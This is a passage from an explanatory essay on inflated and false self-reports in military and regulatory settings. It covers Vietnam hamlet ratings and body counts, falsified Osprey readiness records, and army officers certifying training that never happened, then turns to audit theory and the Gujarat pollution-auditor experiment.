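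Advisers also had little time to rate each hamlet. They spent an average of 12.3 hours a month consolidating their information and filling in the forms, or about 15 minutes per hamlet in a district of 50. The quickest adviser took 45 minutes for his whole district, so he can hardly have reconsidered 18 indicators for every hamlet and must have repeated many of the previous month's grades. In the months after June 1967, the share of sampled districts that changed even one grade fell to between 17 and 55 per cent in three of the four military regions. Pool and colleagues thought this might show that the system was settling down, but advisers copying old forms would produce the same decline.

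Many advisers also misread the instructions. Some gave hamlets an E for medical services because no mobile medical team had visited, even though a good government clinic was a few kilometres away. The guidelines allowed a higher grade in such cases, but these advisers had relied on the shorter descriptions on the small-print worksheet. Advisers also had to state how confident they were in their ratings. Saigon could have used these confidence levels to identify grades that were little more than guesses, but 27 of the 40 advisers thought the levels had little or no value.

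Reviewers in the provinces did not catch many of these errors. They spent an average of 17 hours on the reports, but 8 of the 18 interviewed said they had never disagreed with a rating. Those who had disagreed did so mostly over procedure and occasionally over population figures.

### Language, civilians and workload

Pool and colleagues compared advisers who agreed with the analysts to those who did not. In the table, agreement means that a district's two average ratings were within one grade of each other.

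| Adviser's situation | Districts | Agreed | Adviser higher | Adviser lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language training | 16 | 14 | 1 | 1 |
| No language training | 12 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Civilian adviser in the district | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| No civilian adviser | 19 | 11 | 7 | 1 |
| Fewer than 40 hamlets to rate | 10 | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| 40 to 79 hamlets | 13 | 9 | 4 | 0 |
| 80 or more hamlets | 5 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

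These differences are large and plausible. An adviser who speaks some Vietnamese can talk to villagers without the district chief's interpreter. A civilian is more likely to notice the state of the schools, and an adviser with 30 hamlets can visit a larger share of them than one with 90. If language training made no difference, a gap this wide would arise by chance about 4 times in 100. The figure for civilian advisers is about 3 in 100.

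The study made eleven such comparisons with the same 28 districts, so one or two striking results could be due to chance. The causes are also hard to separate. The army may have sent civilians to quieter districts, or to ones where the military adviser already spoke the language. Pool and colleagues acknowledged that they had too few cases to control for a third factor. Agreement with the analysts is an imperfect test of accuracy, since the analysts could be wrong.

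Advisers who had been in their district longer were more often more optimistic than the analysts. Of the 11 who had been there for up to three months, 10 agreed with the analysts and one was more optimistic. Of the 17 who had been there longer, 6 were more optimistic. The longer-serving advisers might simply have known their districts better, or they might have become attached to them or come to see things as the district chief did. Language courses and extra staff would not necessarily have prevented this.

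### Were advisers inflating their ratings to help their careers?

Pool and colleagues found no evidence that career concerns put pressure on advisers' ratings, although an adviser might reasonably have feared that a falling grade would count against him. Every province official they interviewed denied using changes in HES grades in the reports that decided an officer's promotion. Only one of the 40 advisers said that his superior's likely reaction affected his ratings. Two said that a district chief had pressed them, without success, to change a rating. All of the advisers said that they tried to report honestly.

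This data is also self-reported. Anonymity made it easier for officers to admit inflating grades, but they still had good reason not to admit it in an army study. The province officials had a similar reason to deny rewarding good news.

Besides examining what advisers said, Pool and colleagues tracked how the advisers' ratings changed over the first eight months of a tour. They concluded that there was little tendency to show progress, partly because most of the increases were small. But increases far outnumbered decreases, with more than 50 of the monthly averages for provinces in three of the four military regions showing a net rise and only about ten showing a net fall. The hamlets may really have improved during 1967, and a change in the form in May also led to many new grades. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if advisers reported improvements more readily than setbacks, and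 Pool and colleagues conceded that they could not rule out unreported declines.

The stronger evidence for their view is that advisers did not overrate security, which their superiors presumably cared about most. The lack of attention to the report also supports their view. Pool and colleagues scored the emphasis that district advisers gave it on a seven-point scale, and the average was only 2.8. Most provinces and regional headquarters made little use of it. But the study therefore tested the HES before it mattered much to anyone's career. Pool and colleagues warned that if commanders took more interest, advisers might mistake a demand for accuracy for a demand for progress. Campbell's law raises the same concern, so the 1967 finding is a poor guide to the years when officials cited the national scores as evidence of success.

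Robert Komer, who directed the American pacification effort in 1967 and 1968, defended the Hamlet Evaluation System (HES). According to Cooper and colleagues, he thought that critics objected less to the HES itself than to the simplistic use of its totals to claim progress, and he admitted much truth in that complaint. Komer was defending his own programme, but the distinction is fair, because a grade can help an adviser decide which hamlet to visit next and still be too crude to show who is winning the war.

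### The redesign of 1970

In 1970 an agency of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff listed the old system's faults. More than 250 advisers had each used their own judgement, so a B in one district might have been a C in another. The system also covered only hamlets, which left out large, thinly populated areas of the countryside.

The new version, HES-70, came fully into use in January 1970, after staff had run it alongside the old one for six months. The main change was that advisers answered more specific questions about each hamlet and village instead of choosing the grades, and staff in Saigon worked out the scores. An adviser might report, for example, whether the enemy had attacked on the ground and whether the defenders had driven them off. The designers wanted to keep him from working out which answers would produce the grade he wanted, and Cooper and colleagues thought the designers had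 succeeded.

The US National Archives and Records Administration (NARA) now holds the data, and its *List of Scanned Documentation* shows how the scoring worked. The answers first produced grades on 19 narrow topics, such as enemy military activity, law enforcement and land tenure. The system combined these into six broader grades, then into three for security, politics, and social and economic conditions, and finally into one grade for pacification. A user could therefore see a poor security grade that might not show in the overall grade.

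In January 1971 advisers received a glossary that defined vague words numerically. "Regularly" meant more than half the time, or at least three times a week, while "sporadically" meant one to three times a month. This should have made advisers who saw the same events more likely to rate them the same way.

Central scoring, however, gave advisers no new information. An adviser who had never visited a hamlet still had to ask the district chief how often the Viet Cong came at night, and the answer now went into a more elaborate calculation. Advisers could also still shade individual answers, even if they could not predict the exact effect on the score. An adviser who knew of a problem in a hamlet that none of the questions covered had less opportunity to show it. Cooper and colleagues doubted whether it was entirely good to exclude advisers' overall judgement from the score.

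The new version also made unchanged answers harder to interpret. Advisers answered some questions every month and others only once a quarter, and NARA reports that the files repeat the quarterly answers in the months between. Three identical monthly entries may therefore represent a single observation.

Changes to the form also make trends in the ratings harder to interpret. After the revision of May 1967, between 68 and 91 per cent of the sampled advisers in each region changed some ratings in June, compared with 30 to 70 per cent of districts in the earlier months. The redesign of 1970 was much larger, and another version followed in June 1971. The old and new systems ran side by side for six months in 1969, so an analyst can compare their grades for the same hamlets at the same time.

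Rechecking the hamlets was the best protection against bad ratings. Komer, who was in charge of pacification, had a small staff called the Pacification Studies Group, which included some of the best former province and district advisers. It sent teams of Vietnamese to selected districts to answer the HES questions again, or to survey villagers and compare their attitudes with the ratings. These were back-checks, but the group worked for Komer and chose its districts to meet his needs, so its results could not give an error rate for the whole country. According to Cooper and colleagues, the group's work became more routine after Komer left in 1968. The US embassy's own network of provincial reporters also shrank, and by 1971 only one junior officer remained on that duty, even as the Americans continued to refine the HES questions.

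The last American military advisers left in March 1973 under the Paris peace agreement, but the HES files continue until January 1974. Other people must have supplied the final ratings, so a change in the ratings after the withdrawal could reflect the new raters as well as new conditions in the hamlets.

### Ratings of the South Vietnamese army

Advisers also had to judge the army they were helping to build. In the 1950s, according to Cooper and colleagues, the American military advisory group reported mainly on its own progress in organising, equipping and training South Vietnamese forces. It did not see itself as an intelligence organisation and worried that acting like one would damage relations with the government. It therefore produced much information about what the Americans had supplied, but little about whether the army could defeat insurgents in the countryside.

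From 1968 the American command used a more systematic method, the System for Evaluating the Effectiveness of the Republic of Vietnam Armed Forces (SEER). Advisers serving with South Vietnamese units answered a standard questionnaire about leadership, training and other matters. SEER combined their answers with statistics on the units' strength and operations, including figures for enemy losses based partly on the notorious body counts. Advisers could watch a battalion fight, but they generally relied on its Vietnamese staff's records for strength and desertions. SEER reports therefore mixed direct observation with self-reported data, as American ratings of Afghan units would decades later.

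An adviser who rated the unit he advised was partly grading himself. His replacement might also have different standards, so a unit could appear to improve or decline merely because its adviser had changed. The operational statistics could mislead too, because a battalion in a quiet province could have low losses without being effective.

The case for SEER is that few other Americans saw these units so closely, and that a standard questionnaire at least made every adviser consider the same points. Knowing that a battalion had poor officers was also more useful than knowing only how many rifles it had. The HES study gives some indirect evidence of how reliable the answers were. District advisers agreed with other observers moderately well about military incidents and hardly at all about the quality of local government. If the same was true of advisers with army units, their reports of whether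 a battalion went out and fought were probably more reliable than their opinions of its commander.

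## Body counts and readiness reports in the American forces, 1965 to 2015

American units in Vietnam reported on themselves as well as on their South Vietnamese allies. Their best-known figure was the body count, the number of enemy dead after a fight. Pool and colleagues found little sign that hamlet grades affected district advisers' careers, but a combat commander had good reason to think his body count would affect his own career.

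### The body count in Vietnam

The American strategy was attrition, which meant killing enemy soldiers faster than the Viet Cong and North Vietnam could replace them. The war had no front line whose movement would show who was winning, so the command in Saigon relied heavily on the number of enemy dead.

After a fight, soldiers counted the bodies they could find, and their company reported the number to its battalion. Staff at battalion, brigade and division added up the reports and passed the totals to Saigon. The soldiers who counted belonged to the unit that got the credit, and nobody could recount the bodies a week later. Soldiers could also make honest mistakes, such as counting a body that another unit had already counted or mistaking a dead farmer for an enemy fighter out of uniform.

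Douglas Kinnard, an American officer, worked on operations analysis at the Saigon headquarters in 1966 and 1967. According to the obituary *Douglas Kinnard, Army brigadier general and professor, dies at 91* (2013), he overheard a promising brigade commander tell a senior general that the Viet Cong were getting harder to find. The general replied that brigade commanders were not getting harder to find, which put pressure on the commander without ordering him to lie.

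Kinnard retired as a brigadier general in 1970 and became a political scientist. In 1974 he sent 60 questions to 173 army generals who had held commands in Vietnam between 1965 and 1972, and promised them anonymity. About 111 generals (64 per cent) replied. Of these, 61 per cent said body counts were "often inflated", and 55 per cent called the kill ratio, the ratio of enemy to friendly deaths, a misleading way to estimate progress. Jones, a fellow of the US Army War College, describes the survey in *Post-War Truth Telling*.

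The 61 per cent amounts to about 68 generals. The share among all 173 would rise to 75 per cent if everyone who did not answer the questionnaire thought the counts were dishonest. If they all thought the counts were honest, it would fall to 39 per cent, which is still a large share of generals to reject one of their own army's main measures of success.

The survey is much weaker evidence of how large the inflation was, because "often inflated" could describe many small additions or a few very large ones. Kinnard later told the Washington Post that 61 per cent had called the counts "grossly exaggerated", a stronger claim than the one Jones reports from the book.

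The generals also answered with hindsight, and by then more than half thought that the United States should not have gone beyond advising the South Vietnamese, or that the war had not been worth the effort. Some may have wanted to blame their subordinates, as Luxembourg perhaps did when he complained about his captains. One general wrote that many commanders had made false reports to keep their commands, according to History News Network's *In Praise of Douglas Kinnard*.

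Officers were already complaining during the war, however. *Lying to Ourselves* (Wong and Gerras, 2015) cites a summer 1970 Army War College study in which officers of every rank sampled, from first lieutenant to brigadier general, thought inaccurate reporting was "rampant". The study covered the army's reporting in general, so it supports the generals' account of the pressure more than it supports their opinion of the body count.

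HistoryNet reports that General Frederick Weyand, who led the 25th Infantry Division, said he did not know its body count and had little interest in it. The amount of padding therefore probably differed between divisions, and any ranking of divisions by body count would have partly reflected differences in their commanders' honesty.

Defenders of the body count argued that captured enemy documents supported the totals. This was a serious argument, because Viet Cong clerks who recorded their units' losses had no stake in American officers' promotions. But the Americans had only the documents they happened to capture, and a correct total can also conceal false reports. Suppose the enemy loses 1,000 men in a month, but American patrols find only 600 bodies because comrades carried some away and artillery killed others out of sight. If the units add 400 imaginary dead, the total is correct even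 though they have reported two-thirds more bodies than they found. Headquarters in Saigon could use that total to estimate enemy losses, but it could not use each unit's reports to judge which commanders were doing well.

Even an accurate body count would have been a questionable measure of progress. Long's *On "Other War"* (2006), a review of decades of research at RAND, an American policy research institute, concludes that the number of enemy killed is less relevant against insurgents than in conventional war and may mislead. Losses do not weaken insurgents who can recruit new men as fast as they lose them.

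### How a squadron reports its readiness

In peacetime, superiors judge commanders partly by readiness, the share of a unit's people, equipment and training that is fit for its mission. According to the Department of Defense Inspector General, a Marine Corps aviation squadron reports its readiness to an aircraft group, which reports to an aircraft wing. The squadron's report includes a "C-level" for its overall ability to carry out its core mission and an "R-level" for the condition of its equipment.

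The usual measure of aircraft readiness is the mission-capable rate, which Breaking Defense's *Marines Brush Off DoD IG Criticisms Of V-22 Readiness Reporting* (2013) defines as the percentage of time that aircraft are available to fly rather than down for maintenance or repairs. Squadrons calculate it from work orders, which record when an aircraft had a fault and when mechanics fixed it, and aircraft inventory reports, which list the aircraft to include. An aircraft away for a long overhaul, for example, can be "out of reporting" and left out of the calculation.

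Errors in either kind of record can distort the rate. Suppose 6 of a squadron's 12 aircraft can fly, so the rate is 50 per cent. If a clerk wrongly lists three of the grounded aircraft as out of reporting, the rate rises to 6 out of 9, or 67 per cent, though no more aircraft can fly than before. The opposite mistake, counting an aircraft that is being overhauled, makes the rate too low.

An auditor can check a squadron's readiness figures much more easily than a body count, because the squadron keeps the paperwork and the aircraft are usually still available to inspect.

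### False records at the Osprey training squadron

The V-22 Osprey takes off like a helicopter and tilts its rotors forward to fly like an aeroplane. By late 2000, the Marine Corps badly needed good readiness figures for its version, the MV-22. A crash in April had killed 19 Marines, and the Pentagon had yet to approve full production of 360 aircraft at a cost of nearly $30 billion. According to CBS News' *Top Marines In Osprey Cover-Up?* (2001), the Marines had to show a mission-capable rate of at least 75 per cent before they could get that approval.

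On 21 November, Brigadier General James Amos told the head of Marine aviation in an e-mail that the rate for the first part of the month was 26.7 per cent. He called this a "bad story" and wanted few people to see it. Nine days later, he told reporters that the rate for the first 13 days of November was 73.2 per cent. CBS's sources in the squadron thought such an improvement was impossible. The two figures add up to 99.9 per cent, so someone might have confused the share of aircraft that could fly with the share that could not. But Amos stood by all his numbers and attributed any discrepancy to a new software system.

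A second crash killed four Marines in December, and the Marine Corps stopped flying the Osprey. On 12 January 2001, the office of the Secretary of the Navy received an anonymous letter from someone who claimed to be an Osprey mechanic at New River, the North Carolina base of the training squadron. The writer alleged that the squadron was reporting aircraft as fully mission-capable when they could not fly, and enclosed a secret recording of its commander, Lieutenant Colonel Fred Leberman. CBS News' *More Bad News For The Osprey* (2001) quotes him telling his men that they needed "to lie or manipulate the data" because the programme was in jeopardy.

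The Marine Corps' inspector general began the investigation, but the head of the Marine Corps soon had the Defense Department's inspector general take over. He wanted to avoid any appearance of bias, according to News On 6's *Investigation finds Osprey commander falsified aircraft records* (2001). Investigators conducted 700 interviews and examined 3,000 maintenance documents and more than 219,000 e-mails. They concluded that the squadron had deliberately falsified records from 20 December 2000 to 11 January 2001, after both crashes, and that a small number of other officers had known and done nothing.

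The letter alleged more than two years of deception, but the investigators confirmed about three weeks. Either the mechanic exaggerated or the earlier falsification left less evidence. The confirmed period also began too late to explain the two November figures. CBS's account of the findings does not include the number of false entries, so the case clearly proves intent but does not show how many of the squadron's records were wrong.

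The Department of Defense's *DoD News Briefing* (2001) records that at a press conference on 19 January, Lieutenant General Fred McCorkle of the Marine Corps, who had received Amos's e-mail, denied that Leberman had been under pressure to show better rates. The inspector general found no evidence that any senior officer had ordered or suggested the falsification, but also found that Leberman had acted because he perceived pressure from his superiors. Both accounts could be true, because a lieutenant colonel whose aircraft may face cancellation can tell which figures his superiors would prefer without being given an order.

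The punishments were mild. The Los Angeles Times (2001) reported that Leberman was guilty of dereliction of duty and conduct unbecoming an officer, but not of making false statements, and that his immediate superior was guilty of dereliction for failing to ensure accurate records. Both received letters of reprimand. They could have been confined to their homes for up to 60 days and lost a month's pay, according to the Southeast Missourian's *Osprey investigation finds three liable*. A captain who had known of the false reports was also found liable but not punished.

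### What auditors found in other squadrons

Other squadrons also overstated their readiness, although few had their aircraft's future at stake as the training squadron did. In August 2001, the Naval Audit Service, the Navy's internal auditor, reported that 9 of 15 Marine aviation squadrons it had examined had done so. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to the Congress* (2001), which cites this result, describes accurate readiness reporting as a long-standing problem.

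The Department of Defense Inspector General examined the Osprey again a decade later. *MV-22 Squadrons Could Improve Reporting of Mission Capability Rates and Readiness* (2013) covers six squadrons over fiscal years 2009 to 2011. Five had calculated their mission-capable rates from erroneous records.

| Records | Checked | Found deficient | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries on aircraft status for out-of-reporting periods | 200 | 167 | 84% |
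| Work orders | 907 | 112 | 12% |
| Readiness reports: condition of equipment (R-level) | 265 | 199 | 75% |
| Readiness reports: overall ability (C-level) | 265 | 127 | 48% |

These shares show that the squadrons' rates were unreliable, but not whether they were too high or too low, or by how much. The figure of 84 per cent covers only one kind of entry, and most work orders were adequate. The auditors counted incomplete reports together with inaccurate ones, so a commander who left out a required explanation and one who reported a broken aircraft as fit would both have had a deficient report.

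At least one of the mistakes made the squadron look more ready than it was. Marine Corps Times' *Osprey readiness a challenge years after troubling report* (2015) describes a squadron that reported an Osprey with a dead battery as fully mission-capable for two weeks, until mechanics replaced the battery. In a squadron of 12 aircraft, this error would add about four percentage points to a month's rate.

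The auditors blamed poor training, commanders who did not check the records and too little attention to data quality. They did not accuse anyone of lying, and the low rates offer some support for this view. Marine Corps Times gives a range of 45 to 58 per cent for these years, against a goal of 82 per cent. If those were the squadrons' own figures, people inventing numbers to please their superiors would probably have come closer to the goal. Carelessness can still bias the rates upwards, however. A mechanic who forgets to open a work order makes the aircraft look better than it is, and people who do not want a lower rate have little reason to correct him quickly.

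The inspector general warned that officials could have deployed unprepared squadrons. Breaking Defense rightly stressed the word "could", since wrong paperwork does not prove that an aircraft was unfit. The Marine Corps replied that Ospreys had completed more than 18 deployments and contingency operations in six years with mission-capable aircraft. That is reasonable evidence that the squadrons could do their work, but it doesn't make their monthly figures more accurate.

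By 2015, the Marine Corps had introduced quarterly refresher training and tighter controls on inventory reports. A spokesman also cited better readiness rates for Ospreys between July 2014 and June 2015, 62 per cent for those in the United States and 71 per cent for those deployed. But he acknowledged that the service could not measure the accuracy of its own reporting. The higher rates could therefore reflect aircraft in better condition, different record-keeping or both.

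In another audit, *United States Marine Corps Aviation Squadron Aircraft Readiness Reporting* (2018), the Department of Defense Inspector General examined squadrons that flew F/A-18 fighters and CH-53E heavy helicopters. Defense Daily reported that nine of ten squadron commanders had misreported how many aircraft were ready. This suggests that the reforms had not solved the problem across Marine aviation. It does not show that reporting had become worse, because the auditors looked at different aircraft this time and counted commanders instead of records.

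No official audit from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated these checks. A Navy review of the V-22 in December 2025 gave average mission-capable rates for 2020 to 2024 of 50 per cent in the Navy and Air Force and 60 per cent in the Marine Corps, according to Defense One (2025). People determined to make the aircraft look good would probably not have reported rates this low, but the rates could still be wrong by several percentage points. Moldafsky's (2026) testimony to Congress for GAO, *Osprey Aircraft*, covers a different problem, accidents and the sharing of safety information.

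### Signing for training that never happened

Wong and Gerras, two retired officers on the staff of the US Army War College, wanted to understand why officers who think of themselves as honest certify things that are untrue. They began with the army's training requirements, which Wong had added up in a 2002 study. Higher headquarters required company commanders to complete 297 days of training in the 256 days available.

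The sum may be somewhat too pessimistic, because a company can sometimes meet two requirements on the same day. It was also 13 years old by 2015. But the army's inspector general reached a similar conclusion in 2012 after visiting 16 locations where companies were in the army's cycle of preparation for deployment. The companies could not finish all their mandatory training and administrative tasks at any of the locations.

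A commander whose unit has missed some training can admit it or report that the training took place. According to Wong and Gerras, the army rarely accepts the admission. One officer explained that a commander who truthfully reported 85 per cent would look like a failure next to all the others who had reported 100. False reports therefore make it harder for other commanders to be honest.

Wong and Gerras talked to "scores" of officers and some civilians, including captains at two training bases, majors at Fort Leavenworth, staff officers in the Pentagon and former commanders of battalions and brigades. Many began by insisting that they never gave false reports. After about 20 minutes, they usually started to mention "fudging" or "checking the box".

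The examples then came easily. A nine-man squad would pick its smartest member to take an online course nine times so that every man had a certificate. A captain's unit reported for months that 90 per cent of its vehicles were fit, although he thought they would all break down if ordered to move. Officers routinely invented dates for required counselling sessions and made sure none fell on a weekend.

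Wong and Gerras call it "ethical fading" when such decisions stop feeling like moral ones. An officer may hesitate the first time he signs for a meeting that never took place, but not the fiftieth. He may find it easier to tick a box on a screen than to lie to a superior's face, particularly if he suspects that nobody will read the form. He may also tell himself that the requirement is stupid or that he is protecting his soldiers' leave, and these excuses are more effective because they are partly true.

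Staff officers in the Pentagon who received the compliance data told Wong and Gerras that they did not trust it, and some had sent in bad data themselves in earlier jobs. Wong and Gerras call this "mutually agreed deception". Nobody knows how much to discount the reports, because officers differ in what they are willing to conceal. Some thought it acceptable to conceal the accidental firing of a weapon, while others considered it a serious breach of discipline. A headquarters that discounted every report by the same amount would therefore be unfair to its most honest units.

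False reports did not always make things look better. In Iraq and Afghanistan, units had to prepare a set of slides for each contact with the enemy, and a senior officer said that some stopped reporting contacts to avoid the work. A count of those reports would have made the war look quieter than it was. Ratings of partner forces tended to change over the American unit's tour. One colonel said they fell when his unit arrived and rose when it was ready to leave.

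One captain admitted that he had changed a report of how far a lieutenant had been standing from a bomb, because the true distance might have led to the lieutenant being evacuated for a possible brain injury. The captain feared that his soldiers would die without a leader. Anyone who later used such reports to study brain injuries would have relied on false distances.

These interviews are good evidence that false certification occurred in many parts of the army and of how officers justified it. People seldom invent their own misconduct, and officers of different ranks described similar habits. But the interviews cannot establish Wong and Gerras's broader claim that most army officers routinely lie. Wong and Gerras do not say how many people they interviewed, how they chose them or how many admitted each practice. They may have quoted the most striking stories, and people who are pressed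 repeatedly may exaggerate.

They also did not compare the officers' accounts with the units' records, which would sometimes have been easy. The army required officers to attest on their evaluation forms that they had started a review by colleagues and subordinates within the past three years. Wong and Gerras point out that a computer could have checked this without the officers' attestation.

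## How audits deter and detect false reports

A computer could have caught some of the false certificates that officers in Wong and Gerras's study signed, but most reports cost more to check. A headquarters with hundreds of units cannot count every soldier every month. From the 1970s onwards, economists and auditors worked out how much checking is enough to discourage lying, and which reports to check when there is only enough money to check a few.

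### When a false name pays

Suppose a commander keeps one ghost soldier on his roll and collects the man's monthly pay, w. Each month there is a probability p that the paymaster discovers the false name, stops that month's pay and imposes a penalty worth F. On average, the commander gains (1 − p)w a month when he escapes detection and loses pF a month in penalties. The false name is therefore profitable as long as

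(1 − p)w > pF

To deter the commander, the penalty must exceed (1 − p)/p months' pay. This is how much false pay he will collect, on average, before the paymaster catches him, so any smaller penalty leaves him with a profit. The penalty must exceed 19 months' pay if p is 5 per cent, 99 months' pay if p is 1 per cent, and only 4 months' pay if p is 20 per cent.

Deterrence depends on the chance of being punished, which may be much lower than the chance of being inspected. Suppose inspectors reach half the units each month and spot a given ghost on 40 per cent of their visits, and headquarters punishes the commander in a quarter of the cases they report. Multiplying these rates gives a 5 per cent monthly chance of punishment. The army could double this by sending twice as many inspectors, but punishing half of the reported cases would have the same effect and probably cost less.

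A large enough penalty could in theory make up for very few inspections, but a commander cannot pay more than he owns, and a court may hesitate to ruin an officer over one false name. A heavier penalty also increases the bribe a guilty commander would pay an inspector. Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, traces the idea of controlling corruption through monitoring and punishment back at least to a 1974 paper by the economists Gary Becker and George Stigler. He points out that if the inspectors are also corrupt, more inspections may only move money from one official to another.

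### Which claims to check

The paymaster can save money by deciding in advance which claims will trigger an inspection. *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) studies agreements about income that only its owner can observe unless someone pays to verify it. The model helps explain why so many loans simply require a fixed repayment.

Suppose a borrower owes 100 and is equally likely to have earned any amount from 0 to 200. If he pays the 100, the lender doesn't need to know how much he earned. If he says he can't pay, the lender checks his accounts and takes everything he has. A borrower with 150 who said he couldn't pay would lose all 150 instead of 100, so he has no reason to lie. The lender has to check only about half the time.

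This works because every claim that escapes a check leads to the same payment. If the payments differed, the borrower would choose the unchecked claim that cost him least. The lender checks low claims because a borrower gains by understating his income, but a commander gains by overstating his strength, so a paymaster should check high claims. The paymaster could pay for 500 men without checking when a battalion claimed 500 or fewer, and count the men of any battalion that claimed more. A commander with 480 men would then gain nothing by claiming 520. He would still receive pay for 20 men he did not have, so the rule makes sense only if it saves more on inspections than it costs in overpayments.

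Townsend's model assumes that a check reveals the truth and that everyone keeps to the agreement afterwards. An early modern muster, where stand-ins answered for missing soldiers, met neither condition very well. A paymaster who checks only high claims also learns little about how common false reports are among the rest, and needs a random sample to find out.

### How many names to call

If 5 per cent of the names on a roll are ghosts, an inspector who calls out 60 names at random has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one ghost. Each name has a 95 per cent chance of belonging to a real soldier, so the chance that all 60 do is 0.95 to the power of 60, or about 4.6 per cent.

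| Ghosts on the roll | Chance that 60 names include a ghost | Names needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 45% | 299 |
| 2% | 70% | 149 |
| 5% | 95% | 59 |
| 10% | 99.8% | 29 |

The length of the roll has little effect on how many names an audit needs to check, unless the roll is very short. Checking sixty names tests an army of 60,000 nearly as well as it tests a battalion of 600.

Measuring the share of ghosts takes a much larger sample than finding a single ghost. If 3 of the 60 names turn out to be ghosts, the best estimate is 5 per cent, but the true share could reasonably be from 1 to 14 per cent. The inspector would need to call about 450 names to estimate the share to within two percentage points. If he finds no ghosts among 60 names, he still cannot rule out that nearly 5 per cent of the names on the roll are ghosts.

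Sampling also deters large frauds better than small ones. On a roll of 600, a single ghost has only a 10 per cent chance of being among the 60 names, so the penalty must exceed nine months' pay to deter the fraud. A commander with 30 ghosts on the same roll has a 96 per cent chance of being caught. If finding one ghost leads to a full count, he will probably lose the false pay for all 30 that month, and even a small additional penalty makes the fraud unprofitable.

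These calculations assume that the inspector can tell a ghost from an absent soldier, and a stand-in from a real soldier. To do this, he has to trace the absent soldiers and check the identity of those present, which usually takes much longer than calling the names.

### What each kind of check can miss

Random selection prevents a commander from steering the inspector towards his best company, as long as someone else draws the sample. But the inspector can sample only from the list he has, so he will miss anything the unit or developer left off it.

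Surprise visits give a commander less time to fill the ranks, but they are hard to arrange when the inspector depends on the unit for access. Each visit also covers only one day, when the unit may be unusually full or empty for innocent reasons.

A back-check, in which a second person collects the same data again, tests the first collector as well as the unit. It works best soon after the first measurement, before the facts can change. It will miss an error that both collectors make, for instance because they used the same faulty instrument or asked the same village chief. The two collectors may also collude if they meet often enough.

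An auditor can also compare a report with a record that somebody kept for another purpose. A hospital that treats a battalion's wounded, for example, has little reason to make its admissions match the battalion's payroll. The two records may still differ without fraud because they cover different dates or define a soldier differently. The auditor needs to know how large a discrepancy such differences would produce before he can treat the rest as fraud.

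Statistical signs of fabrication are the easiest to look for, because an auditor can check for them without leaving the office. Strength figures that never change are suspicious, and so are test results that cluster just within a limit. But a careful forger can vary the figures, and a cluster may have an honest cause, so these signs are more useful for deciding where to send an inspector than for proving fraud.

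### Auditors and polluters in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly report from a certified auditor, who visited three times a year to measure their pollution. Sensible safeguards limited each audit team to 15 plants a year and each audit firm to three consecutive years at the same plant, and let the regulator decertify auditors who filed false reports. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor, an arrangement that can also compromise outside audits of AI developers.

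Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, would have cost about 40,000. Many auditors were therefore presumably not taking all the measurements they reported.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator in 2009 and 2010. Of the 473 eligible plants in the industrial regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, they randomly selected 233 for the new system and left 240 under the old one.

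Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees from a common pool. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced back-checks of a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. Near the end of that year, the colleges also back-checked some plants under the old system without warning the auditors.

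Under the old system, auditors reported that 73 per cent of plants had readings for suspended particles, an important air pollutant, between 75 and 100 per cent of the legal limit, and that only 7 per cent exceeded it. The back-checks found 19 per cent in this range and 59 per cent above the limit. The cluster just below the limit would not have proved fraud by itself, since plants might have cleaned up just enough to comply or the regulator might have set the limit to suit them, but the back-checks made both explanations implausible. They also found more very low readings than the auditors had reported, perhaps because inventing a compliant figure cost an auditor less than measuring the real one.

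The next table covers all the pollutants. The percentages are approximate because they come from the researchers' statistical estimates.

| Readings within the legal limit | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| According to the back-checks | 56% | 62% |
| According to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Difference (percentage points) | 29 | 5 |

Under the old system, 44 per cent of readings were really over the limit, and auditors reported about two-thirds of these as acceptable. Under the new system, they did so for about one in seven of the readings that were over the limit. Pollution can change between an audit and a back-check, but such changes would have made some of the auditors' readings too high and others too low, so they can't easily explain why the auditors were so much more lenient under the old system.

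The same audit firms reported more truthfully when their client could not dismiss them and someone might check their work, so better auditors volunteering for the new system doesn't explain the result either. Fifteen of the 34 firms in the second year worked under both systems at once. Comparing each firm with itself over the two years, Duflo and colleagues found that auditors were 18 percentage points less likely to report compliance at plants assigned to them than at plants that had hired them.

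Some false reporting continued under the new system. For suspended particles, auditors still put 39 per cent of plants in the narrow band below the limit, compared with 14 per cent in the back-checks. The audit data also left out plants that submitted no report, which made up between 26 and 36 per cent of each group in a given year. Duflo and colleagues suspected that these included especially dirty plants under the old system.

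### Did the plants pollute less?

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants under both systems, including plants that had not filed reports. Average pollution was lower under the new system by 0.21 standard deviations, a measure of how widely readings vary. The reduction was mainly in water pollution. The effect on air pollution was small and could have been due to chance.

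The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. This fits how the regulator imposed penalties. It threatened to close a plant or ordered its power disconnected in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where pollution was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70 per cent of cases where it was over ten times the limit. A plant slightly over the limit therefore risked little by reporting honestly.

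The size of the effect is uncertain. A few plants under the old system had extremely high readings, and capping the highest 1 per cent of readings reduces the estimated improvement from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues thought the extreme readings were genuine, because these plants had long records of violations and other high results. Even the smaller estimate suggests that the more honest audits changed what some plants did.

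The experiment cannot show which reform mattered most. Every plant in the new system got an assigned auditor who was paid from the common pool and could be back-checked, and the bonus for accuracy followed in the second year. To separate the effects of these reforms, the researchers would have needed to give different reforms to different groups, and they had too few plants to do this reliably.

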